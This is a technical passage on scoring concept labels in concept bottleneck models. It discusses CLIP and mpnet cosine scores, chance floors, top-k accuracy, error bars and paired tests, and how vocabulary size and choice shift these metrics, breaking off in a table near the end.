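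$$w_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{0.9902-0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.80,\qquad w_{\text{mpnet}}=\frac{0.9746-0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.49$$

This test would therefore give a CLIP cosine score of 0.80 if every label were wrong in the way those 50 were. With w fixed at 0.80, 50% accuracy gives a score of 0.90, and 75% accuracy gives 0.95. A change of ten percentage points in accuracy changes the score by only 0.02.

A second test by Oikarinen and Weng fits this pattern. They labelled the output neurons of a network trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, using a list of candidate labels that included the right one for 267 of them. On those 267, CLIP-Dissect was right 58.1% of the time and Network Dissection 43.8%. Their CLIP cosine scores were 0.911 and 0.889, a difference of 0.02 for methods 14 percentage points apart in accuracy. A correct label scores 1, so if the cosines cover the same 267 neurons,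 the wrong labels average 0.79 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.80 for Network Dissection. If the cosines cover all 365, the wrong labels average about 0.84 for both.

Very different models can have the same average cosine similarity. An average of 0.90 may mean that half the units have exactly the right label, with a cosine of 1, and the other half have labels at 0.80. It may also mean that no unit has the exact label but all of them have close paraphrases at 0.90. A histogram of the individual cosines distinguishes these cases.

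### Measuring the floor

To read a score, we need to know what it would be if the labels had nothing to do with the units. This is the floor. An evaluator can estimate it by pairing each intended label with a random candidate, averaging the cosines and repeating this a few hundred times. There is also an exact formula. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the unit-length embeddings of the J intended labels, and $\bar v$ the average for the M candidates. The mean cosine over all J × M pairs is simply $\bar u\cdot\bar v$. If each intended label appears once in the vocabulary, J of these pairs are exact matches with a cosine of 1. Taking them out gives

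$$F=\frac{M\,\bar u\cdot\bar v-1}{M-1}$$

With 872 concepts and $\bar u\cdot\bar v=0.65$, the correction lowers the floor only from 0.6500 to 0.6496. With ten concepts, it would lower the floor to 0.611.

The floor is an average over random pairs, so some pairs will fall below it. A few random pairs will be related, such as "stripes" and "striped fur". If the whole vocabulary describes parts of birds, most pairs are related to some degree and the floor will be higher. The higher floor is appropriate because a unit labelled at random from such a list would also get a related label fairly often.

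A matching function can score above the floor F even when its labels carry no information about individual units. This happens, for example, if it assigns "an animal" to every unit and "an animal" lies close to most labels. Shuffling the assigned labels among the units detects this failure. The average score over all shuffles is $\bar u\cdot\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the mean embedding of the assigned labels, with each label counted as often as it occurs. In the "animal" example, shuffling changes nothing, so the shuffled and observed scores are equal. A useful set of labels should score clearly higher than the shuffled average.

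Labels that are similar to every other label can account for much of the variation in a set of cosines. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared activations for sounds with activations for texts that describe them. Between 88% and 100% of the variation in the cosines came from labels that were similar, or dissimilar, to all the others, and at most 9.7% came from whether the labels matched. These figures come from audio-language models and a comparison across modalities, so they don't transfer to CLIP's text space, but the same check can be used there. Computing each intended label's average cosine with the whole vocabulary shows whether one floor suits all units.

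Published values give a rough idea of what to expect, and they vary too much to borrow:

- Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 5,000 image captions with one another using CLIP's text network. The mean cosine was 0.51 and the lowest was 0.01. They seem to have taken the vectors just before CLIP's final projection into the shared space, so the figure may not match the one for finished embeddings.
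- *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports average similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between sets of prompts for an image generator.
- *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) compared the ten CIFAR-10 labels with the ImageNet class names, nearly all of which have nothing to do with them. The labels were still much closer to these class names than to photographs of what they describe, for which the cosine peaked at around 0.25.

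Network Dissection's score of 0.693 also suggests a floor somewhat below 0.69 for ImageNet class names in ViT-B/16. Its labels come from a list that doesn't contain those names, so none can match exactly, but some are probably close enough in meaning to raise the score above the floor.

### Rescaling

With the floor in hand, a linear rescaling puts random labels at 0 and exact matches at 1:

$$S'=\frac{S-F}{1-F}$$

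Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for chance in the same way. The table applies the formula to four results from Oikarinen and Weng's ImageNet test. The three floors are assumptions, chosen to show how much the corrected scores depend on them.

| Labels | CLIP cosine score | Rescaled, floor 0.60 | Rescaled, floor 0.65 | Rescaled, floor 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
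| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 English words | 0.790 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The choice of floor barely affects scores near 1, but it can turn a score of 0.79 into anything from 0.30 to 0.48. A guessed floor is therefore of little use for the scores most labelling methods get.

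Rescaling doesn't change the order of two models that share a floor, and it doesn't turn the score into the fraction of units labelled correctly. A rescaled score of 0.5 could come from a set of labels where half are exact and half are random, or from one where all are moderately close. Rescaling also assumes that an increase from 0.70 to 0.80 is worth as much as one from 0.90 to 1. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) replaces this assumption by mapping cosines to people's similarity ratings of sentence pairs, on a scale from 0 to 5. Applying this to concept labels would require ratings of short phrases, which may behave differently from sentences.

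A floor also applies only to the encoder, label wording and label set used to compute it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested several labelling methods on the final layer of an ImageNet network of the same design. It reports 0.707 for Network Dissection, compared with 0.693 in the original paper, and 0.794 for CLIP-Dissect with the Broden concept list, compared with 0.739. The difference for CLIP-Dissect is more than half the range across all methods in the new comparison, which runs from 0.703 to 0.794. Different network weights, label wording or encoder settings could explain these differences, so a ranking that combines scores from separate papers would be unreliable.

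### Why unrelated labels score so high

Trained encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the cosine of two unrelated texts would be close to 0. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* gives the typical deviation from 0 as about $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$-dimensional vectors, which is 0.04 for a 512-dimensional ViT-B/16 embedding.

Liang and colleagues found that this happens before any training. In an image network with random weights, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99. They proved that, under mild conditions, a random layer followed by a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) very probably makes two vectors more similar, so the effect builds up with depth. CLIP's image and text encoders start out in two different cones, and training keeps them apart. This separation is called the modality gap, and its cause is still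 disputed. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the loss function, too little training and biased training data.

The loss partly explains why training leaves the cone in place. Each text embedding can be written as $\bar v+\delta_m$, where $\bar v$ is shared by all texts and $\delta_m$ is specific to text m. Its cosine with an image x is then $x\cdot\bar v+x\cdot\delta_m$. When CLIP learns to choose the right text for an image, $x\cdot\bar v$ is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the choice. In a text-text cosine, however, both embeddings contain $\bar v$, which adds $\lVert\bar v\rVert^2$ to every pair. For a long list of texts, this amount is almost exactly the floor.

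A template adds to the shared component. "A photo of striped fur" and "a photo of a traffic cone" share three words and the form of a caption, so we would expect a higher floor than for the bare labels. An evaluator who uses a template therefore needs to compute the floor with the same template. Length may matter too. CLIP takes its text embedding from a single token at the end of the text. In an experiment with 400 synthetic captions and one fixed image of random noise, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found that cosines based on this token vary with caption length. In a vocabulary that mixes "fur" with "a long tail with black and white rings", pairs of similar length may therefore have higher cosines.

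A high floor makes the score hard to interpret, but doesn't by itself make it bad at ordering pairs. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders against human judgements of sentence pairs. Cosine did worse than rank-based measures where a few directions held much of the variance. The share of variance in the single largest dimension best predicted how far cosine fell behind, with a correlation of 0.95. The average cosine of random pairs, which is the floor, predicted it less well, at 0.69. In GPT-2, random sentence pairs have a mean cosine of 0.996 and one dimension holds 41% of the variance. For mpnet, no other measure improved on cosine. Parupudi did not test CLIP, though *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* describes CLIP's embeddings as much less crowded than those of language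 models like GPT-2. Anyone with a list of label embeddings can compute the variance share, and Parupudi treats values above 0.01 as a warning.

### Does the cosine between two texts measure their meaning?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic doubt, that the cosine of two learned embeddings can be arbitrary. It studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films, in which the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will choose the item. Under one common training objective, we can multiply a dimension of every item vector by a constant and divide the same dimension of every user vector by it. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change. For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first dimension gives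 (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8, and the data give no reason to prefer either value.

This problem mostly doesn't affect CLIP, because its training loss uses cosines. Tripling a dimension of the text embeddings would change their lengths, and therefore the image-text cosines in the loss. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine as a remedy. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that the ambiguity disappears when all embeddings have length one.

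CLIP's loss never compares two texts or two images. Mistretta and colleagues argue that similarities between texts, or between images, are therefore uncalibrated. If two captions both have a cosine of 0.25 with the same photograph, their cosine with each other can geometrically be anything from 2 × 0.25² − 1 = −0.875 to 1, and the loss does not directly favour any value in that range.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this freedom exists only if we look at one anchor at a time. They make the argument for images, with texts as anchors, but the same algebra applies to texts, with images as anchors. If the rows of a matrix X are the embeddings of d linearly independent images, the cosines of a text embedding t with those images are s = Xt, so t = X⁻¹s. A text's cosines with these images therefore determine its embedding, so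 two texts' cosines with the images also determine the cosine between the two texts.

The experiments suggest that CLIP's text-text cosines are only modestly unreliable. Mistretta and colleagues took a caption, searched for an artificial image input whose CLIP embedding matched it, and used that image embedding to look for other captions of the same photograph. With CLIP ViT-B/32, mean average precision rose to 40.6%, from 37.7% when captions were compared directly. Direct comparison would have done far worse if text-text cosines were close to arbitrary. Herzog and Wang offer another explanation for the corresponding result on images. They suggest that converting to the other modality makes the embedding concentrate on one dominant concept, but they did not test this on texts.

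If a text's embedding follows from its similarities to images, as in Herzog and Wang's algebra, two labels will have a high text-text cosine when CLIP associates them with the same pictures. "Sky" and "clouds" are then close because they appear together, even though they name different things. This partly suits a test of visual concepts, but it also means that labels with opposite meanings can have nearly identical embeddings.

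### Errors that cost too little

Negation is the best-documented case. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) plots the embeddings of 24 captions that affirm an object and 24 that deny it, for each of several objects. The two groups overlap in CLIP's text space, while a text-only sentence encoder separates them. When choosing among four captions for an image, CLIP was right 82% of the time if the correct caption affirmed something and 3% of the time if it denied something. Larger CLIP models were no better. The paper's explanation is that training captions rarely mention what is absent. Fine-tuning on millions of captions with negations raised accuracy on a similar test from 39% to 54%, so an evaluator with many negated labels might consider such a model.

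A bottleneck for chest x-rays might well have a unit labeled "no pleural effusion". If that unit responds to effusions, its label is the opposite of what it detects, but its CLIP cosine score will be only slightly lower than if the label were correct. The score probably also changes little between opposites without a "no", such as "open beak" and "closed beak", because their captions describe similar pictures in similar words.

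Attributes are a more common problem, because many concept lists consist of them. In CUB, for example, the attributes for blue and red wings differ in one word, but a unit that detects red wings would badly mislead a user who reads "blue wing" in an explanation. If half the units in a model had the right body part but the wrong colour, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 for each such pair, and the other half were exactly right, the model's mean cosine similarity would be 0.975.

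The cosine also gives too little weight to which adjective describes which noun, as in "a black wing and a white belly" versus "a white wing and a black belly". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that a learned linear transformation of the text embeddings lowers the cosine between a caption and a permuted version of it. So CLIP's text embeddings contain information about how words are combined, but the cosine makes little use of it without such a transformation.

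The cosine is symmetric, so it can't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. A unit intended for "a beagle" and labelled "a dog" gets the same value as a unit intended for "a dog" and labelled "a beagle", even though the first label is true but vague and the second is false for most of the images that the unit should respond to. Oikarinen and Weng mention that their method sometimes makes the first kind of error, giving a more general label than it should.

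Using the same CLIP model to fill P and to compute the score can make this leniency worse. The profiles of two candidates m and n differ on image $x_i$ by $E_I(x_i)\cdot(E_T(t_m)-E_T(t_n))$. If the two texts are close in CLIP's text space, their profiles tend to be close too, and the matching function will easily confuse them. Because the score uses the same text space, the most likely confusions are also the ones that lower the score least.

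An evaluator can easily check how serious this problem is for a given vocabulary by writing twenty or thirty pairs of each of five kinds and comparing their average scores. The five kinds are paraphrases, pairs that differ in one attribute, opposites, pairs of a broader and a narrower term, and random pairs. If colour swaps average 0.93 and paraphrases 0.92, the score can't distinguish a wrong colour from a correct paraphrase in that vocabulary, and rescaling won't help.

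### What the score does well, and what mpnet adds

The CLIP cosine score gives partial credit for near matches. If a unit's intended label is "stripes" and its assigned label is "a striped pattern", an exact-match test counts an error, though the difference doesn't matter to a user. The score also works when the right answer isn't available. MILAN generates free-form descriptions, which will rarely match the exact class name, and Oikarinen and Weng report no accuracy for it. The cosine score lets them compare it with methods that choose from a list.

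Top-1 accuracy counts all 50 of CLIP-Dissect's wrong labels in the ImageNet test as failures, but cosine similarity gives them partial credit. In mpnet's embedding space, their similarity to the correct labels averages 0.49, while Network Dissection's labels average 0.295 over all neurons. CLIP-Dissect's mistakes are closer to the correct label, on average, than Network Dissection's labels are, which suggests that many of them are near misses, such as a similar breed of dog.

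Computing the score with mpnet as well adds almost no work, and it can separate methods that score almost the same with CLIP. In Ji and colleagues' results, Network Dissection and FALCON, a method that describes neurons using a large collection of web captions, score 0.707 and 0.703 in CLIP's space but 0.326 and 0.219 in mpnet's. Because mpnet was trained only on text, two labels should not be close in its space just because they appear in the same photographs. Mpnet was also not used to compute the matrix P.

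An encoder trained only on text, such as mpnet, can give a low similarity to two phrases that describe the same visual pattern. Like CLIP, it may also place "red wing" near "blue wing", because the phrases share a word and occur in similar sentences. Its values aren't percentages either, so mpnet needs its own floor, measured on the same labels. If one model beats another in both the CLIP and mpnet spaces after rescaling, the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one encoder. If the two spaces rank the models differently, as they do for MILAN and Network Dissection, the evaluator should read the labels.

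## Top-k concept accuracy: how to compute it and what a value means

Top-k accuracy doesn't depend on how similar two labels are, so it avoids the main difficulty with the CLIP cosine score. However, a pass at k = 5 can mean several things, and a difference of a few points between two models may be noise.

### Computing the score

Top-k accuracy is the share of units whose intended label has rank r ≤ k when the candidate labels are sorted from best to worst match with the unit. The individual ranks are worth keeping because other summary statistics are computed from them.

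Here is an invented example with three units and eight candidates. The matching function is correlation, and the intended label's score is in bold.

| Candidate | Unit for "striped fur" | Unit for "a long tail" | Unit for "hooves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped fur | **0.71** | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| stripes | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| a zebra | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| a long tail | 0.24 | **0.44** | 0.30 |
| hooves | 0.38 | 0.27 | **0.33** |
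| a mane | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| dry grass | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| a fence | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Sorting each column gives the ranks. The last column below is the reciprocal rank, 1/r, and its average over the units is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

| Unit | Rank r | Top-1 | Top-5 | 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped fur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| a long tail | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| hooves | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
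| Average | | 33% | 67% | 0.50 |

A random ordering of eight candidates would pass 62.5% of units at k = 5, so a real test needs a much longer list.

Top-k accuracy needs a rule for ranking tied candidates. *SAFRAN* (2021), a paper on predicting missing facts in databases, lists five: give the correct answer the best rank in the tied group, the worst, the average, a random one, or whichever the sort happens to produce. Exact ties between concept profiles are rare, but a unit whose output never changes ties on every candidate, because its correlation with each is 0/0, which most software stores as "not a number". Code that finds the rank by counting the candidates with a higher score will count none, so the unit passes at rank 1. Evaluators should count such units as failures and use the worst rank for other ties.

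### What the cut-off discards

Top-5 accuracy counts a label at rank 6 and a label at rank 600 equally as misses. A unit whose label is at rank 6 may well respond to something close to that label, while at rank 600 hundreds of other concepts fit the unit better. In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) consider the score less suitable for comparing models for this reason. They study the prediction of missing facts, where the same score is called "hits at k". The table compares top-5 accuracy with three other summaries of the ranks, for two invented sets of five units that differ only in the last rank.

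| Summary | Ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | Ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Mean rank | 2.0 | 120.8 |
| Geometric mean rank | 1.4 | 3.6 |

*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) describes MRR as a soft version of hits at k. It has no sharp cut-off but depends mostly on the best ranks. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a unit's score by 0.5, while a fall from 6 to 600 lowers it by only 0.165. MRR is therefore useful for telling a first place from a third, but it barely reflects how bad the failures are. The mean rank has the opposite problem, because one very bad unit can outweigh all the others. Hoyt and colleagues propose the geometric mean as a compromise. For a concept bottleneck, it is probably more informative to report accuracy at several cut-offs, such as 1, 5,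 10 and 50, and to list the worst units by name.

The cut-off also discards information about the units that pass. A unit can pass at top-5 even if as many as four other concepts match it better. In the example above, the unit for "a long tail" passes, although both "a mane" and "a zebra" match it more closely.

### Choosing k

The usual argument for k = 5 is that a vocabulary contains several ways of saying the same thing. If "stripes" and "a striped coat" rank just above "striped fur", the unit fails at k = 1 but passes at k = 5.

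However, a unit passes under top-5 accuracy even if four other labels rank above its own, whatever those labels mean. Suppose a vocabulary contains "a red wing", "a blue wing", "a black wing", "a white wing" and "a brown wing", and all five units have learned to respond in the same way to any wing. Their activation profiles are identical, so they produce the same ranking, probably with the five wing labels at the top. Top-5 accuracy is then 100%, although none of the units distinguishes between colours. Top-1 accuracy is 20%, because only one of the five labels can come first.

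The more synonyms a concept list contains, the larger k needs to be. Javadi and colleagues delete a new concept if its text similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.9, which should remove most close paraphrases. More of the labels that outrank an intended label will then be different concepts, so their top-5 accuracy is more lenient than it would be if the list were full of paraphrases.

An evaluator can check this by reading the candidates ranked above the intended label for each unit that passes at k = 5 but fails at k = 1. For a few hundred units this takes an hour or two. A stricter alternative is to list, before the test, the candidates that count as the same concept as each intended label, and require the best match to be one of them. This accepts "stripes" for "striped fur" but not "a blue wing" for "a red wing". If that is too much work, the evaluator should at least fix k in advance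 and report top-1 accuracy alongside top-k accuracy.

### The exact label must be in the list

A unit can't be scored correct if its intended label isn't a candidate. Oikarinen and Weng's Places365 accuracies, 58.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 43.8% for Network Dissection, therefore cover only the 267 of 365 neurons whose class name was among the Broden candidates. If the other 98 counted as failures, the accuracies would be 42.5% and 32.1%.

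It is reasonable to leave out units whose class name is missing from the candidate list, because they would be scored as wrong whatever they detect. But the accuracy then describes only 73% of the layer, and those units may not be typical, since classes whose names appear in a general list may be easier to recognise. A paper should report both the number of units scored and the number in the layer.

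When the vocabulary is the model's own concept list, as in Javadi and colleagues' test, it contains every intended label. An outside vocabulary may lack some of them. For example, the 20,000 common English words that Oikarinen and Weng use elsewhere are single words, so a unit for "striped fur" would fail automatically. The evaluator can add the missing labels to the list, or use only the CLIP cosine score, which doesn't need an exact match. Differences in wording can cause the same failure on a smaller scale, for example if the list has "hat" and the model has "a hat". Storing each intended label's position in the list is safer than comparing strings.

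### How precise is the percentage?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. We can treat concepts the same way when estimating how well a training method works, since another run of the pipeline would have produced other concepts. When we only want to evaluate one finished model, we have already tested all its units, so the choice of units adds no uncertainty, though the choice of images still does.

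If the J units were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p would be

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{J}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.96 standard errors to each side. One of Javadi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models has a top-5 accuracy of 71.8% over 872 concepts. The standard error is 1.5 points, and the interval runs from 68.8% to 74.8%. For a model with 142 units and an accuracy of 80%, the interval would be 73% to 87%.

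This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If all of 20 units pass, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2J}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{J}+\dfrac{z^2}{4J^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{J}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Units are not independent, however. "Striped fur" and "stripes" have similar concept profiles, so if CLIP scores one of them badly, both units are likely to fail. Miller corrects for this by putting related items into groups and adding a term to the squared standard error:

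$$SE_{\text{grouped}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\sum_{\substack{j\in c\\ j\neq i}}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if unit i passes and 0 if it fails, $\bar s$ is the average, and c runs over the groups. The extra term is positive if units in the same group tend to pass or fail together. In three language tests, the grouped standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the simple one. The 1.9 comes from maths questions that appear in several languages, perhaps the closest parallel to near-synonymous labels.

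For a label-free CBM, the groups could be the concepts that the language model listed for the same class, or clusters of labels with similar mpnet embeddings. If the 872 concepts form groups of four, and the correlation between passes within a group is 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.58, and the margin of 3.0 points becomes 4.7. Real groups will be less uniform. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's formula still estimates the right variance when some groups are much more redundant than others, while a model with one shared correlation only approximates it.

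All the units also share the same probing images, which can make their results dependent. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) studied a similar problem in face recognition, where one photograph appears in many comparisons, in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*. In their simulations, confidence intervals that ignored this dependence were often too narrow. They recommend Wilson intervals with a variance adjusted for it.

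### Comparing two models

Javadi and colleagues' model scored 71.8%, and a version trained without a term that protects old concepts from drifting scored 68.8%. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 3-point gain has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from −1.3 to 7.3, so it could easily be noise.

But this calculation ignores that both models have units for the same concepts. Some concepts are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out if we compare the models unit by unit. Let b be the number of concepts that pass only in the better model and c the number that pass only in the other one. McNemar's test uses just these two counts:

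$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The two accuracies correspond to about 626 and 600 passes, so b − c is 26. The gain is significant if b = 60 and c = 34, which gives a z of 2.7, but not if b = 113 and c = 87, which gives 1.8. For a difference of 26, the number of changed units, b + c, must be below about 176 for the gain to be significant. We can't work out b + c from the two percentages, so a paper that compares models should also report b and c.

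The CLIP cosine score allows the same kind of comparison. Each unit gives a difference between the two models' cosines, and the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √J. If the two pipelines deleted different units, a paired test can use only the concepts that both models kept. For related labels, Miller gives a version of the paired formula that sums the differences within groups.

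A small bottleneck may have too few units to show whether two models differ in accuracy. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given gap with 80% probability. A CBM has a fixed number of units, so it makes more sense to calculate the smallest gap the test could detect with that probability. With 142 units per model and accuracies near 80%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 13 percentage points. A paired comparison can detect smaller gaps if the models mostly fail on the same concepts.

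### Resampling the images

These formulas don't measure how much the result would change with other probing images. In the resampling experiment of *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a neuron's most frequent CLIP-Dissect label appeared on average in only 51% to 67% of the runs, depending on which of three networks was tested. Covering 90% of the runs took three to six labels. Units trained to match one concept may be more stable than these neurons, but top-1 accuracy in particular could depend on which images are in the set.

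Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, deals with tables in which both the rows and the columns are samples, such as film ratings by customers. Resampling individual ratings badly understates the uncertainty, because ratings of the same film resemble one another. Owen resamples the rows and the columns separately instead, which slightly overstates it. For a bottleneck, the rows are images and the columns are units:

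1. Draw N images with replacement, and use the same draw for all units and for both models in a comparison.
2. Recompute the matching scores and ranks against the full vocabulary.
3. Draw J units with replacement, or whole groups of related units, and average their passes.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The vocabulary must stay complete in step 2, because resampling the candidates along with the units would remove some intended labels from the list. Step 3 does not apply when the evaluator is measuring the uncertainty about one finished model.

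Owen's analysis covers averages and smooth functions of them, but a rank can jump when two candidates have close scores, so the result is only approximate. Resampling also adds noise to the scores, so if many intended labels are only narrowly in the top k, the resampled accuracies will tend to fall below the original one. It is therefore better to use their spread than to take their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as an interval.

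### How the two scores can disagree

The cosine score depends on the best match, while top-5 accuracy depends on the intended label's rank, so the two scores can order a pair of models in opposite ways. In this invented example, each model has 100 units.

| Best match | Cosine | Intended label in top 5? | Units in model A | Units in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended label | 1.00 | Yes | 50 | 50 |
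| An unrelated label | 0.65 | Yes | 35 | 0 |
| An unrelated label | 0.65 | No | 15 | 0 |
| A closely related label | 0.90 | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| A closely related label | 0.90 | No | 0 | 30 |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | | | 50% | 50% |
| **Top-5 accuracy** | | | 85% | 70% |
| **CLIP cosine score** | | | 0.825 | 0.950 |

Model A is 15 points ahead on top-5 accuracy, and model B is well ahead on the cosine score. Many of A's units might respond to their own concept but more strongly to something in the background, so that a "hooves" unit matches "dry grass" first and "hooves" second. B's vocabulary might contain many similar labels, so that six other wing colours outrank "a brown wing" for the brown-wing unit. Neither score shows which model has the more trustworthy labels. A's errors would be easier to notice, because an unrelated best match stands out in a list more than a similar but wrong colour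 does.

Only units whose intended label doesn't rank first can cause such a reversal. The scores can therefore disagree only slightly when top-1 accuracy is near 100% for both models, and much more when it is near 50%.

In Javadi and colleagues' results, cosine similarity and top-5 accuracy appear to rank two sets of units differently. On the bird dataset CUB with 20 training phases, units trained on SigLIP scores have a higher cosine score than units trained on CLIP scores (0.837 against 0.830) but a lower top-5 accuracy (49.4% against 53.4%). This may be a copying error, though. The same table also lists both SigLIP values under CIFAR-100, where another table gives the same model a cosine score of 0.890, not 0.837.

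## How the number and choice of candidate concepts change both scores

Adding candidate concepts can raise one score and lower the other, even though no unit has changed. Suppose the unit for "striped fur" fits "dry grass" best and "striped fur" fifth best. It passes at k = 5 and contributes, say, 0.65 to the CLIP cosine score. If the evaluator adds "stripes" and it ranks first, the unit's cosine rises to perhaps 0.92, but "striped fur" drops to sixth and the unit fails at k = 5.

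### When the exact label is missing

For units whose intended label isn't a candidate, only the cosine score is useful. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the same ImageNet neurons on the same images with five candidate lists:

| Candidate list | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| 3,000 English words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| 10,000 English words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
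| 20,000 English words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

The paper concludes that a larger concept set improves its method. A longer list is more likely to contain a word close to the class name, or the exact name if it is a single word. The CLIP cosine rises by 0.044 when the list grows from 3,000 to 20,000 words. Replacing a label of average quality with the exact class name for 17% of the neurons, and leaving the other labels unchanged, would produce the same rise. The equivalent share for the mpnet cosine is 19%. New exact matches could therefore explain most of the gain in both spaces, but so could labels that are closer to the class name without matching it.

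In this comparison, the choice of concepts affects the scores more than the number of concepts. The 1,000 class names give by far the highest scores, although the longest word list is 20 times as long. Broden's concepts and the 3,000 words score almost the same, and which set scores higher depends on which of the two encoders is used.

An evaluator can work out the highest score that a given list allows. For each unit, take the candidate whose text is closest to the intended label, and average these cosines:

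$$C=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_m\,\cos\big(E_T(t_m),E_T(t^*_j)\big)$$

Adding candidates can raise C but never lower it. If C is 0.88 for a list of common words, a score of 0.79 is only 0.09 below the best possible result. The rescaling formula from the section on the CLIP cosine score then becomes (S − F)/(C − F), with the floor F measured on the same list. When every intended label is in the list, C is 1 and the formula is the same as the earlier one.

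### When the exact label is present

If the list already contains the intended label, adding another candidate can only lower that label's rank or leave it unchanged. This holds for any matching function that scores each candidate separately, such as correlation or cosine cubed. With SoftWPMI, a new candidate also changes the scores of the existing ones, so the label's rank could occasionally improve.

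A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Call every candidate other than the intended label a distractor, and suppose that each one outranks the intended label with probability p, independently of the others. There are M − 1 distractors, so the number that outrank it follows a binomial distribution. The unit passes if that number is at most k − 1:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy}=\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(M-1,\,p)\le k-1\big)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{M-1}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-1-i}$$

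*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) derives the same expression for recommendation systems, where a test ranks one relevant film or product against a random sample of others. In that setting, an item with rank r in the full catalogue of n items has p = (r − 1)/(n − 1). We can likewise read p for a concept unit as the share of phrases in a large pool that fit the unit better than its own label does.

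If p = 0.003, meaning that three distractors in a thousand outrank the label, then with 872 candidates about 2.6 distractors outrank it on average, and top-5 accuracy is 88%. With 1,700 candidates, the average rises to 5.1 and top-5 accuracy falls to 42%. Javadi and colleagues' test used vocabularies of these sizes for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so two sets of equally good units could differ by 46 percentage points because of vocabulary size alone.

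Developers can therefore raise their reported top-k concept accuracy by shrinking the concept list, and may lose little classification accuracy. When Javadi and colleagues trained on a random quarter of their CIFAR-100 concepts, average class accuracy fell only from 68.8% to 65.5%. With 218 concepts, a quarter of 872, the binomial model with p = 0.003 gives a top-5 accuracy of 99.9%.

### When some units are harder than others

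The calculation above gives every unit the same p, which is unrealistic. At p = 0.003 and M = 872, top-1 accuracy would be 7%, and CI-CBM's cosine scores of around 0.9 would be hard to reach with 93% of the labels wrong. In a more plausible model, many units have almost no phrases that outrank the correct concept, and a few have hundreds. The table compares the two cases.

| Units | Top-1, M = 872 | Top-1, M = 1,700 | Top-5, M = 872 | Top-5, M = 1,700 |
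|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.003 | 7% | 0.6% | 88% | 42% |
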